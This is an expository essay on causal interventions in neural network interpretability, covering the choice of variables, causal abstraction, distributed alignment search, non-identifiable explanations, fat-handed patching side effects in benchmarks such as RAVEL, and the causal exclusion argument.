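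Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, doubts that interventionism can favour high-level variables at all. On this reading, the theory's only firm requirement is that a variable have at least two possible values. Early versions also rated explanations by how many what-if questions they answer, and by that standard a more detailed explanation always beats a less detailed one. Proportionality was supposed to correct this, but it gives no reason to prefer the coarser variable "over 30 or not" to a variable with just two values, 50 mph and 20 mph. If a car crashes at 50 and not at 20, both variables fit the effect equally well.

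One could also require the variable's values to cover all the possibilities. Franklin-Hall argues that this goes too far, because it favours explanations so abstract that they are nearly empty. The variable with the widest coverage would be something like "whatever makes this car crash, or not". Franklin-Hall thinks that balancing coverage against stability does no better, and that interventionism, like every other causal theory of explanation, needs a more substantive restriction on variables.

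Both failures are easy to reproduce in interpretability. A researcher who wants to explain a plural verb can cite the full activation vector, which can be used to answer more what-if questions than "the subject is plural" but doesn't help anyone understand the network. The researcher can also cite "whatever state of this layer produces a plural verb", a variable that controls the output perfectly but explains nothing because it is defined by that output. A method that searches for variables that control the output has some risk of finding this one.

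### Neurons, heads, subspaces and learned features

A single neuron does well on the first two criteria. It holds one number, so there is only one way to set it to a given value, and a researcher can do so whatever values the other neurons in its layer have. It does less well on proportionality. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, and networks often spread one concept over many neurons, so changing one neuron usually affects other concepts and only part of the intended one.

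An attention head's output is an unambiguous variable when taken as a whole vector, but "whether the head is active" is not. Replacing the output with zero, its mean or a resampled value all count as switching the head off, yet they can have different effects on the model's answer. Naming the replacement value in the causal claim removes the ambiguity.

A subspace consists of all the vectors that can be built from a few chosen directions. Patching a subspace replaces only the part of the activation that lies along those directions. As in the cholesterol neuron example, whether this intervention is well-defined depends on what happens to the perpendicular part, so the causal claim should specify that too.

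Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that researchers train to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a long learned list, each multiplied by a coefficient. The hope is that each feature matches one concept, which would make it a proportional cause. Independent fixability suffers, however, because the list is usually much longer than the activation. Take an activation of two numbers and a list of three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The activation (1, 1) is the third feature with coefficient 1, and it is also the sum of the first two. Switching the third feature off and the other two on changes nothing in the network. What the coefficients are depends partly on the autoencoder's preference for short sums. (Real features can also be entangled, so that changing one disturbs the concept another is supposed to carry.)

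So none of these units is good or bad in itself. The criteria can count against a proposed variable, but they cannot show that a given network contains it.

### Causal abstraction

The theory of causal abstraction, which was the basis for the test on the network that adds three numbers, is the main attempt to fill that gap. The low-level model L is the network, with one variable for each neuron, and the high-level model H is the simpler algorithm. An alignment assigns each variable of H its own non-overlapping block of neurons and a function that converts the block's values into a value of that variable. Some neurons may remain unassigned.

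H is an abstraction of L under this alignment if, for every intervention i in some agreed set,

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L_i is the network after the intervention, and Run gives the resulting values. The function τ translates a state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and ω translates an intervention on one into an intervention on the other. Changing the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then changing the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that the equation could hold without specifying where each high-level variable is located in the network; the blocks specify those locations.

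Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard give a small example in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. The input is four bits, x₁ to x₄, and the task is to decide whether the two pairs match in the same way, that is, whether both pairs are equal or both unequal. An obvious algorithm has three steps:

- B₁ = 1 if x₁ = x₂, otherwise 0
- B₂ = 1 if x₃ = x₄, otherwise 0
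- C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0

The network's first layer has four neurons. The first two compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), and the other two do the same for x₃ and x₄. The first two sum to a = |x₁ − x₂|, and the other two sum to b = |x₃ − x₄|. The later layers compute |a − b| − 0.99a − 0.99b, and the network's answer is 1 if this is zero or less. The proposed alignment maps B₁ to the first two neurons and B₂ to the other two.

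We can test this on the base input (0, 0, 1, 0), whose first pair is equal and whose second is not. Here a = 0 and b = 1, so the final formula gives 0.01 and the network correctly answers 0. We then run the network on a source input whose first pair is (1, 0) and copy the values of its first two neurons into the base run. This makes a = 1 and leaves b = 1, so the formula gives −1.98 and the answer flips to 1. The algorithm also gives C = 1 when B₁ is set to the source's value, 0, and B₂ stays at 0.

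*Causal Abstraction* calls the proportion of such tests on which the two agree the interchange intervention accuracy. If base and source are always the same input, it reduces to ordinary accuracy on the task. Over all possible pairs of inputs, the alignment above scores 100%. An alignment that assigns B₁ to the first neuron alone scores 11/16, or about 69%, because that neuron detects (1, 0) but not (0, 1). A patch that did nothing would score 50%, since base and source have the same value of B₁ in half the pairs. A partly right alignment can therefore score in the sixties, not far above a patch that does nothing.

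### Searching for the alignment

Geiger, Harding and Icard built their network by hand. Networks that learn the same task by gradient descent tend to mix their variables across neurons. Geiger's group found no set of neurons in a trained network that corresponded to B₁ and B₂, but they did find the two variables after rotating the layer's coordinates.

A two-neuron example shows why a rotation helps. Suppose a layer stores a and b as s = (a + b)/√2 and t = (a − b)/√2. The base run has a = 0 and b = 1, so (s, t) is about (0.71, −0.71). The source run has a = 1 and b = 0, which gives (0.71, 0.71). Patching neuron s does nothing, since its value is the same in both runs. Patching t makes the whole layer match the source run, which changes both a and b, so neither patch changes a alone. But a is the component of the activation along the direction q = (0.71, 0.71). Replacing only that component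 with its value from the source run gives (1.41, 0), which changes a to 1 and leaves b at 1.

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds such directions automatically. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as activation patching in a transformed basis. With k perpendicular directions q₁ to q_k, each of length 1, the patched activation is

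h′ = h_base + Σⱼ [qⱼ · (h_source − h_base)] qⱼ

A researcher chooses a high-level model, one of its variables, a site in the network and a subspace size k. For each pair of inputs, y is the answer the high-level model would give after the corresponding intervention. DAS then adjusts the subspace's directions, keeping the network's weights fixed, to minimize the sum over all pairs of −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the patched network gives to y. Finally, the researcher measures interchange intervention accuracy on held-out pairs. The original method requires a manual search for k, while a later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns k along with the rotation.

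*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced the method, reported perfect alignments on two tasks, one about equality and one about whether one word entails another. The equality variable held up under closer inspection, but the entailment variable did not fully, because its subspace broke down into smaller parts that recorded which words were present. Patching a record of the two words would also change the entailment verdict, so the perfect score was compatible with a variable other than the hypothesized one.

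DAS also reverses the order of an ordinary experiment, in which the experimenter chooses X and then tests whether it affects Y. DAS starts with the desired effect on Y and searches for an X that produces it. Choosing X by its effect on Y introduces a circularity that ordinary interventions avoid. A flexible enough search is almost guaranteed to succeed on the training pairs, so only the held-out pairs are evidence. Even success on those pairs doesn't rule out a direction that works through a dormant pathway, one that ordinary inputs never use.

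### Any algorithm on any network

How much flexibility is too much? A rotation is only one way to transform an activation, and the definition of causal abstraction does not require it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allow the alignment map to be any invertible function on a layer, and they prove that under five assumptions every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that performs it. The assumptions are:

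1. The possible inputs can be listed, as finite strings of text can.
2. At every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
3. At every layer, any output can be reached from some activation.
4. The network has enough room to lay out the algorithm's variables in their order.
5. The network solves the task.

These assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second holds almost surely for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding, and they concede that the third can fail in theory.

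Roughly, the theorem holds because every input produces a distinct activation, so an unrestricted map can work as a lookup table. It assigns each activation the value the algorithm's variable would have for that input and stores the remaining information separately. An interchange intervention then combines the variable's value from the source with the remaining information from the base. In general no input produces that combination, so the map can send it to any activation, and by the third assumption some activation always yields the answer the algorithm requires. The map therefore does the computation that the network was supposed to do.

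Such a table might exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn one. They compared single neurons, linear maps (the kind DAS uses) and reversible neural networks of various sizes. On a version of the two-pairs task, with a small network trained to near-perfect accuracy, the linear maps did much worse at the third layer than at earlier layers. A researcher would infer a variable's location from this kind of difference. With the non-linear maps the difference disappeared, and accuracy was close to perfect at every layer. On a network with random weights, the most complex map still scored over 80%.

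Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on completing sentences with names like "Mary and John". The high-level variable was whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. They could align the algorithm with the 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which never learn this task, and could align it perfectly with untrained models of every size. In the 410-million-parameter model, which starts to solve the task at around training step 3,000, an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% from the start. Linear maps came close to that score only when the model was fully trained, and their scores rose roughly in line with its performance.

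A network with random weights seems unlikely to be running an algorithm for finding the right name, but a powerful enough map can still recover the names and their order from one of its activations. High interchange accuracy in this case depends on both the map and the network.

The one failure was with an algorithm that copies the first object and compares everything later. Accuracy stayed around 50% for every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to their reversible networks being too small. Geiger, Harding and Icard write that the maps the theorem guarantees proved strikingly hard to find in practice, even with reversible networks of many layers. That is true of this algorithm, but the other results show the opposite.

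### Many explanations of one small network

The problem extends beyond exotic maps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to check every candidate explanation by brute force. Their example network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1. They asked which logic gates the network uses to compute XOR and where in the network those gates are.

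They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still give the right answers when everything else is removed. They found 85, and on average the neurons in each could be consistently read as logic gates in about 536 ways. Then they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate gates. Both algorithms fitted with an interchange accuracy of 100%, in 159 different ways. Together, the two searches produced more than 45,000 explanations of one tiny network, most of them incompatible with each other.

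As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of matches rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit method and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm method. No network had exactly one match under the circuit method, and fewer than 2% had exactly one under the algorithm method. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the matches to one either. Training a network to compute several gates at once did reduce the count, up to about four gates. A language model has to do many things with the same neurons, so it may have fewer valid explanations than a network with one job, but nobody can enumerate them to find out. The nearest Méloux and colleagues came was a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, where they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

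Unlike Sutter and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues used simple alignment maps, which pick out groups of neurons and sort their values into zeros and ones. So even with simple maps, there may be no unique answer. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also makes the general point that there can be more than one alignment map between a given network and a given algorithm.

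### Restricting the maps, and testing them on new inputs

The most common response is to allow only linear maps. Later layers begin by applying linear operations to an activation, so they can probably read any variable that a linear operation can extract from it. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no case in which a large pretrained language model stores a causal variable non-linearly, although some small recurrent networks do. The linear maps in the Pythia experiments also improved as the model learned, as one would expect. Sutter and colleagues find the case for linear maps suggestive but admit that they cannot turn the intuition into an argument. Their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which implies that even a linear map can learn part of the task itself.

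More recent evidence also counts against treating linearity as a guarantee. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives conditions under which linear maps link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the hypothesized variable, and finds such cases in experiments. In one, the alignment had the subject's gender controlling whether the verb was singular or plural. The risk grew as the maps became more expressive. But the paper does not recommend simple maps in every case, because a variable that a linear map misses may still be present in non-linear form.

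I think most researchers would agree that testing on new inputs is a better check than any restriction on the maps alone. A map that acts as a lookup table works only for the inputs it has stored. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on sentences with entirely different names, its accuracy collapsed.

The loss of accuracy shows that the map had recorded particular names instead of finding where the model represents their order. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a more positive result. Huang and colleagues used linear maps to locate variables in language models and found that this helped to predict the models' behaviour on altered versions of a task. For example, a model that checks whether a price lies between two numbers might be given the price in Turkish lira instead of dollars. If the same subspace still carries the comparison, the alignment provides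 information that was not in the original test pairs.

Geiger, Harding and Icard build on this in their reply to Sutter and colleagues' theorem. They relate the theorem to an old debate, in which Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that on a naive definition almost any physical object implements almost any computation, since one can always map its states onto the computation's states. Many philosophers expected causal requirements to solve this problem, but the theorem indicates that they don't.

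A second small circuit illustrates an odd mapping. It computes D₁ = B₁ and then the final answer D₂ in one step from all four inputs, without computing whether the second pair is equal. One can still define B₂ as "1 if D₁ = D₂", which always has the right value, and in these variables the circuit becomes the three-step algorithm. But setting B₁ to 0 while leaving B₂ alone requires both fixing D₁ at 0 and rewiring D₂ so that it depends only on x₃ and x₄. Intuitively, the circuit doesn't run the three-step algorithm, though a suitable set of manipulations makes it behave as if it did.

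Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network matched to an algorithm by a contrived mapping still implements the algorithm. An interventionist wants answers to what-if questions and a means of control, and the mapping supplies both. But it may lack explanatory value, because people rarely want to explain only a fixed list of inputs and outputs. They want to know what the system will do with new inputs or after further training, and a contrived mapping doesn't help them predict that. If a child uses the three-step method to solve the two-pairs task with shapes and faces, we expect the child to solve it with arrows too. On this view, the right class of mappings may differ between brains and language models, and between tasks.

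The reply is persuasive about explanation, but it limits what patching results can establish. High interchange accuracy shows that a certain kind of control is possible. To show that the network itself uses the variable, a researcher needs further evidence from new names, new formats and controls such as running the same search on an untrained network.

### Is relativity to variables a defect?

Woodward originally defined causation relative to a set of variables, then dropped the reference to a set from his most general notion, contributing cause. The change fits a common intuition that causal relations are objective, so whether X causes Y should not depend on which variables a researcher lists. In *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022), Parkkinen argues that the change was a mistake because it leaves interventionism with two concepts of an unmediated causal relation. The two concepts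 do not apply to the same cases, but within any given set of variables they never lead to different conclusions about what one could change by manipulating what. Interventionism is meant to supply concepts that are useful for reasoning about manipulation, so a distinction with no consequences for manipulation has no place in it.

Causal claims can be objectively true even though they are relative to a choice of variables. If the variables are total cholesterol and HDL, raising the total by 10 raises the risk by 10. If they are total cholesterol and LDL, raising the total by 10 lowers the risk by 10. Both claims are true, and the apparent contradiction goes away when both parties name their variables. Many disputes about patching can be resolved the same way, because one group has held the perpendicular directions fixed, or averaged over different prompts, and the other has not.

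Parkkinen's defence helps less with the XOR network. For each of the two algorithms, a researcher can change certain neurons and get the output that the algorithm predicts, so both algorithms are true as claims about manipulation. But a researcher who asks how the network computes XOR usually expects one answer. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether that expectation is reasonable. They compare the situation to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that posit different underlying quantities and make identical predictions.

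## Interventions that change more than the concept they aim at

A researcher who has chosen a variable may still be unable to change it alone. Causal modellers call an intervention on X fat-handed when it also changes another cause of Y by a route that does not run through X, much as a fat hand reaching for one chess piece knocks over others. Scheines's *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies* credits the term to Kevin Kelly. A fat-handed intervention violates M4, because the other cause no longer has its old value, and M2, because the intervention reaches Y without going through X.

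Some of these experiments can be repaired. If the intervention also changes a variable Z that affects Y, and the researcher measures Z, Scheines recommends checking whether X and Y are still associated among cases with the same value of Z. If the intervention acts on Y directly, with no variable in between to measure, the experiment can't support any conclusion about X. In a neural network, a patch can reach the output only through activations, and a researcher can read all of them but may not know which combination of them represents Z.

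Biologists have had the same trouble with gene knockouts. In *Exact Bayesian structure learning from uncertain interventions* (2007), Eaton and Murphy gave knockouts as an example of an intervention that can be modeled as perfect, but warned that most interventions are less precise. Many laboratories now knock out genes with CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen place but also cuts at other, unknown places. *Permutation-Based Causal Structure Learning with Unknown Intervention Targets* (2019) calls these off-target effects severe. If a cell dies after a researcher knocks out gene A, the fatal cut may have been in gene B, and a researcher who treats A as the only target will then blame the wrong gene.

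Eaton and Murphy studied chemicals that act on an uncertain set of proteins in human immune cells. They added each chemical to the causal graph as a variable, then estimated both which proteins it acts on and how the proteins are linked. On simulated data from a five-variable network, their method recovered as much of the structure as perfect interventions would have revealed, though it needed more data. So a fat-handed experiment can still be informative if researchers work out what else it affected.

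### A worked example

A patch on a raw activation vector doesn't have this fault, since the vector is the whole of X. The fault appears when X is a concept. Suppose a layer has two units, h₁ and h₂, and the later layers compute

y = h₁ + 2h₂

h₁ encodes the concept, but the researcher doesn't know this and has to estimate a direction for it. On prompts where the concept is present, h₁ is higher by 1 on average, and h₂ also happens to be higher, by 0.5. Subtracting the average activation on prompts without the concept from the average on prompts with it gives the direction (1, 0.5).

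Adding the direction (1, 0.5) to the activation once raises h₁ by 1 and h₂ by 0.5, so the output rises by 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. Raising h₁ alone would have raised the output by 1. Half of the measured effect therefore comes through h₂, and the researcher has overestimated the concept's effect by a factor of two.

Epidemiologists face a problem with the same structure when they ask whether obesity causes cancer. Nobody can set a person's obesity directly. An exercise programme can reduce it, but may also affect cancer risk in other ways. Etievant and Viallon (2019), in *Which practical interventions does the do-operator refer to in causal inference?*, show that when it does, the effect of obesity itself captures only part of the programme's effect. In simple linear models without interactions, that part is the programme's indirect effect through obesity. Adding (1, 0.5) in the two-unit network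 is like starting the programme. Its total effect is 2, of which 1 is the indirect effect through h₁.

### Where the extra changes come from

One reason a patch can change more than the intended concept is that the prompts differ in more than that concept. "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" differ in a single word, but the two buildings differ in city, country, national language, age and purpose. Patching the whole vector at the landmark's last token changes all of these together.

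An intervention can also change more than its target concept when it changes a neuron that responds to several concepts. If the concepts' directions are at right angles, rotating the coordinates, as DAS does, can separate them completely.

Rotation can't fully solve the problem when feature directions overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define superposition as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A space can't have more mutually perpendicular directions than dimensions, so some of the feature directions must overlap. A readout along one feature's direction then also picks up any overlapping features present in the same input, an effect they call interference.

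Suppose a model represents three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). On a prompt where only the second feature is present, with strength 1, the activation is (−0.5, 0.87), and its projection onto the second direction is 1. If a researcher adds the first feature's direction, the activation becomes (0.5, 0.87) and the projection onto the second direction falls to 0.5, even though the researcher meant to change only the first feature.

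On a prompt where none of the features is present, the same addition takes the second reading from 0 to −0.5. If the next layer replaces negative readings with zero, as in many networks, this side effect disappears. The same intervention can therefore affect only its target on one prompt and be fat-handed on another. Networks can tolerate overlap between features because most features are absent most of the time, so they rarely interfere on ordinary inputs. An experimenter who adds a direction to many different prompts can't rely on interference being rare.

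### Moving Paris to Japan

Several benchmarks test for side effects by changing one attribute of an entity and checking whether the others stay the same. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each of its 3,552 cities has six attributes: country, language, latitude, longitude, timezone and continent.

They tested the language model Llama2-7B, patching the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name. For example, to test whether a subspace holds a city's continent, they run a prompt that asks which continent Paris is in, and set the subspace to its value from a run on a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should become "Asia". Then they make the same patch while the model completes "People in Paris speak", and the answer should still be "French". The Cause score is the proportion of cases in which the target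 attribute changes as it should, the Iso score is the proportion in which the other attributes stay the same, and the Disentangle score is the average of the two. The table gives four of the eight Disentangle scores, as percentages.

| What the researchers patched | Entities not seen in training | Prompt templates not seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
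| A DAS subspace, trained to change the target | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| A DAS subspace, also trained to leave other attributes alone | 60.1 | 65.6 |

On prompts that the model answers correctly, a patch that did nothing would score about 50%, because it would preserve every other attribute but almost never change the target. The sparse autoencoder scored slightly lower than that. Part of the reason may be that an autoencoder reproduces activations imperfectly, so passing an activation through it changes the activation even when nobody edits a feature. This autoencoder was also small, with 16,384 features.

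Training for Cause alone gave fat-handed subspaces. In one case, patching the subspace for a city's continent also changed its timezone 62% of the time. Adding the Iso objective removed much of this spillover. It separated language from continent, but not country from language or latitude from longitude. All five methods that trained on attribute labels or on the desired answers failed to separate these same pairs. This suggests that the entanglement is a property of Llama2-7B rather than a weakness of any one method, though the experiments covered only one token position, and attributes may be spread over several tokens or layers.

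A change in another concept can be a consequence of the intended change rather than a side effect of the patch. If Paris were in Japan, it would be in Asia, so a model that works out the continent from the country should change its answer about the continent when a patch changes the country. M4 allows this because the continent then lies on the path from the country to the output. Huang and colleagues nevertheless count the change as a failure when they calculate the Iso score for "country", so a perfect score would require a model that places Paris in both Japan and Europe. A low Iso score can therefore mean either that the patch was fat-handed or that it directly changed only its target and the model inferred the other changes from the new value.

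Later benchmarks keep this design. *MIB* (2025) includes a task on the country, continent and language of cities. Its high-level model has a separate variable for each attribute and outputs the one the prompt asks about. Half of the counterfactual prompts ask about a different attribute from the base prompt, so replacing the whole vector fails completely. The results generally indicate that the three attributes are separable, though the evidence is weaker in Llama-3. *SAEBench* (2025) uses the same approach to grade sparse autoencoders. Researchers train a mask that selects which of Tokyo's feature values to copy into the representation of Paris, then check that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French.

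### Off-target effects of features

Clamping a sparse-autoencoder feature fixes its coefficient at a chosen value for every prompt. This adds the feature's direction, multiplied by the chosen value minus the natural one. If a researcher clamps a feature to 5, a prompt where it was 0 gains five units of the direction, and a prompt where it was 8 loses three. Any concept that overlaps the direction goes up in one case and down in the other, and an average over prompts may hide both changes.

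In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) added a fixed amount of each feature's direction instead, to avoid these sign flips. For 300 features in each of four models, the study counts how many features at a later layer move by more than a small threshold, relative to the size of the change in the model's logits.

In GPT-2 small, features whose directions lie close to many others tended to disturb more later features (rank correlation 0.466), as one would expect if superposition causes the side effects. In Pythia-70M, however, feature geometry predicted the side effects poorly. The best single predictor there and in Llama-3.1-8B was how strongly a feature's direction directly affects the logits. Duan concludes that the side effects are partly predictable in advance, but that the useful predictor differs between models.

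The count overestimates fat-handedness because it includes changes that M4 permits. For example, if a feature for Japan activates a later feature for Tokyo, the change in the Tokyo feature counts as spillover even though it is a normal consequence of representing Japan.

Duan's measure of consistency is less open to this objection. For each feature, Duan averages the change in the logits over many prompts and measures how closely the change on each prompt aligns with that average, where 1 is perfect alignment. Duan selected the features predicted to behave best and tested them on new text. They averaged 0.61 in GPT-2 small but only 0.22 in Llama-3.1-8B. With alignment that low, a feature has no single effect on the output that a researcher could report without also describing the prompts.

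Other studies measure side effects by counting wrong answers. *CorrSteer* (2025) reports a side-effect ratio for Gemma-2 2B, which amounts to the share of changed answers that changed for the worse. For three variants of a method that steers with selected features, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.25 on the exam-style benchmark MMLU and 0.41 to 0.50 on its harder version, MMLU-Pro. A ratio near 0.5 means the intervention broke about as many answers as it fixed. The ratio doesn't show whether the damage came from the target feature or from something else that changed with it.

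### Making the hand thinner

The simplest remedy is a tighter prompt pair. To study how a model represents a city's country, a researcher could pair Paris with Geneva instead of Tokyo. Both are French-speaking European cities in the same timezone, so if the patch changes the model's answer about the country, the language, continent and timezone can hardly be responsible. But if the researcher trains a DAS subspace on pairs like these, a subspace that carries both country and language will score just as well as one that carries country alone, because copying "French" over "French" changes nothing. Tight pairs reduce confounding in the effect measured on those pairs, but they don't show that the subspace carries only country. The researcher also needs pairs that differ in language as well as country, and questions about language, to test that.

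Patching a smaller subspace also helps, but if the subspace is too small to carry the whole concept, the patch understates the concept's effect. Huang and colleagues varied the patched subspace from about 1% to about 50% of the available dimensions. Larger subspaces generally changed the target more reliably but disturbed the other attributes more. Their best method used about 4%. In the worked example, the researcher moved along a single direction, the smallest possible subspace, and still changed h₂. The choice of layer also matters. For the "country" subspace, the Iso score rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

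Control concepts, like the other attributes in these benchmarks, are the most informative check because they show what else the patch changed. But they cover only the attributes someone thought to list. If a researcher checks five other attributes of Paris, and size and fame are not among them, changes to those two go undetected. The usual scoring also misses partial changes, since it records only whether the answer changed. A patch could cut the model's preference for "French" from 5 logits to 1 and still be scored as leaving the language unchanged.

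Many experimenters also add a random direction of equal size to check whether any disturbance of that size would have changed the output. This check is worthwhile, since Shi and colleagues cite evidence that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. But it does little to detect fat-handed interventions. An estimated direction errs towards whatever varied with the concept in the data, and random directions almost never reproduce that error. Llama2-7B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so the cosine between a random direction and any given concept's direction is typically about 1/64, or 0.016, much smaller than the cosine of about 0.45 between (1, 0.5) and the h₂ axis.

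If the researcher has identified h₂, a more exact repair is available. Holding h₂ at its base value while adding (1, 0.5) changes y by 1, the correct answer. A second fat-handed intervention would do as well, provided that it mixes the two units differently. Adding (1, −0.5) changes y by 1 − 1 = 0. Writing a and b for the effects of h₁ and h₂, the two experiments give

- a + 0.5b = 2
- a − 0.5b = 0

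and therefore a = 1 and b = 2. Either intervention alone moves the two units in lockstep and can't separate them. Eberhardt and Scheines, in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, make a related point about planning experiments. In the worst case, finding the causal structure among 16 variables takes 15 experiments if the researcher randomizes one variable at a time, but 5 are enough if the researcher can randomize many at once and independently. They warn that results like these do not hold in general for fat-handed interventions, which change two variables in a correlated way.

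### Wrong size or wrong cause

How serious the researcher's mistake is depends on what the later layers do with h₂, not on the direction (1, 0.5) itself.

| What the later layers compute | Effect of raising h₁ by 1 | Effect of adding (1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| y = h₁ + 2h₂ | 1 | 2 |
| y = 2h₂ | 0 | 1 |
| y = h₁ − 2h₂ | 1 | 0 |
| y = h₁ − 4h₂ | 1 | −1 |

In the first row, the concept is a cause, but the estimate is too large. In the second, the concept does nothing, and h₂ produces the whole measured effect. In the third, the estimate misses a real cause, and in the fourth it has the wrong sign. A researcher who sees only the last column cannot tell which row applies.

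An upper limit on the side effect can be enough to show that the target concept, h₁, affects the output. Suppose a researcher has shown, with control concepts, that the intervention moves h₂ by at most 0.5, and that one unit of h₂ changes the output by at most 2 in either direction. Then h₂ contributes at most 1 in either direction. If the measured effect is 2, h₁ must contribute between 1 and 3, so it does affect the output, though the size of its effect is uncertain. If the measured effect is 1, h₁ contributes between 0 and 2, so it may have no effect. In general, when effects add up, the researcher can conclude that h₁ has an effect only if the side effect is provably smaller than the measured effect.

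The effect of changing two units together doesn't always equal the sum of their separate effects. Suppose y = h₁h₂ and both units are 0 on the base prompt. Raising either unit alone leaves y at 0, but adding (1, 0.5) to (h₁, h₂) raises y to 0.5. There is no correct way to divide this increase between the two units, so bounds that come from moving each one separately don't help. Holding h₂ at 0 correctly shows that h₁ has no effect on y for this prompt, but that result doesn't extend to prompts where h₂ is not 0.

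Even a side effect that only distorts the size of the measured effect can be serious when a researcher compares sites, as in most patching sweeps. Suppose patching one site has a measured effect of 2, half of it through another concept, and patching a second site has an effect of 1.5, all of it through the target concept. The first site looks more important for the target concept, but its effect through that concept is only 1.

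Some side effects are harmless, because M4 applies only to causes of the chosen Y. If a patch to the continent subspace also changes the language of Paris, and Y is the answer to a question about continents, the language change probably doesn't affect Y. The researcher can still say that the subspace affects the answer, but not that it encodes only the continent.

A change in country is more worrying, because a model may work out the continent from the country. A patch that moves Paris to Japan might then change the continent answer to "Asia", even at a site that holds no separate record of the continent. The direct test is to repeat the patch while holding the country's subspace at its base value, which requires country and continent to be separable. No method that Huang and colleagues tried could separate country from language in Llama2-7B. A patch that changes a city's country in that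 model therefore supports a claim about country and language together, and the effect cannot yet be credited to either one alone.

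## Concepts and the activations that realise them

Llama2-7B may entangle country with language, but another model could store the two separately, and a better patch could then change one without changing the other. In every model, whatever the method, a concept still overlaps with the activation a researcher reads it from, because the concept cannot change while the activation stays the same. Philosophers say that the concept supervenes on the activation.

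Suppose a model completes "The keys on the table" with "are" and "The key on the table" with "is". One number, s, in the activation at some site is 1 when the subject is "keys" and −1 when it is "key", and the later layers make the logit for "are" minus the logit for "is" equal to 4s. Let the plural feature P be 1 if s is above 0, and 0 otherwise. P describes the network's state, not the sentence. Raising s from 1 to 3 leaves P at 1, but changing P from 1 to 0 requires lowering s to 0 or below.

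### The exclusion argument

Most researchers would happily say that the plural feature causes the verb form. In papers from 2009 onwards, the philosopher Michael Baumgartner argued that Woodward's original theory rules out claims of this kind. He was mainly concerned with the view that mental states depend on brain states without being identical to them. If brain states already do all the causal work, they seem to exclude mental states from doing any, hence the name "causal exclusion". Applied to P, the argument has five premises:

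1. P causes the verb form only if some intervention on P changes the verb form while every variable that is not on a route from P to the verb form stays fixed.
2. An intervention on P may affect the verb form only through P.
3. P cannot change unless s changes.
4. P and s are different variables, and neither causes the other.
5. The later layers compute the verb form from s, by a route that does not run through P.

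P does not cause s, so s is not on a route from P to the verb form. An experimenter would therefore have to hold s fixed while changing P, which is impossible. Anything that changes P also changes s, and s affects the verb form by its own route, so no manipulation of P is an intervention on P with respect to the verb form. Either problem is enough to conclude that P does not cause the verb form. The same reasoning applies to other high-level variables, which implies that they cause nothing.

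Leaving s out of the causal model does not help. Baumgartner and Gebharter point out in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* that Woodward defines causation, but not intervention, relative to a set of variables. The route through s therefore disqualifies the manipulation as an intervention even if the model omits s.

The exclusion problem does not arise if a researcher defines the plural feature P as the number s itself, because there is then only one variable. The same is true of a DAS subspace if the high-level variable is defined as the activation's component in that subspace. But many high-level models use variables with a few values, such as "singular" and "plural", and many different activations correspond to each value.

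The same argument would also show that neither s nor any other activation causes anything. A computer stores s as an electrical state in a memory chip, and s cannot change unless that state changes. Even the best-supported claim in the field, that a raw activation vector affects the output, would then be false. This is a good reason to suspect the definitions rather than give up on high-level causes.

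### Woodward's amendment

Woodward changed the definitions in a paper he first circulated in 2011. He indicated the revised definition of a cause without stating it in full, so Baumgartner and Gebharter had to reconstruct it. On their reconstruction, an experimenter who tests whether X causes Y no longer has to hold fixed the variables that X or Y supervenes on. The new definitions also allow an intervention on X to affect Y through a variable that X supervenes on.

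Suppose a researcher patches s from the "keys" run into the "key" run. This raises s from −1 to 1, P from 0 to 1, and the logit difference from −4 to 4, so the model writes "are". The amended definitions allow s to change and to carry the effect, so under them P causes the verb form.

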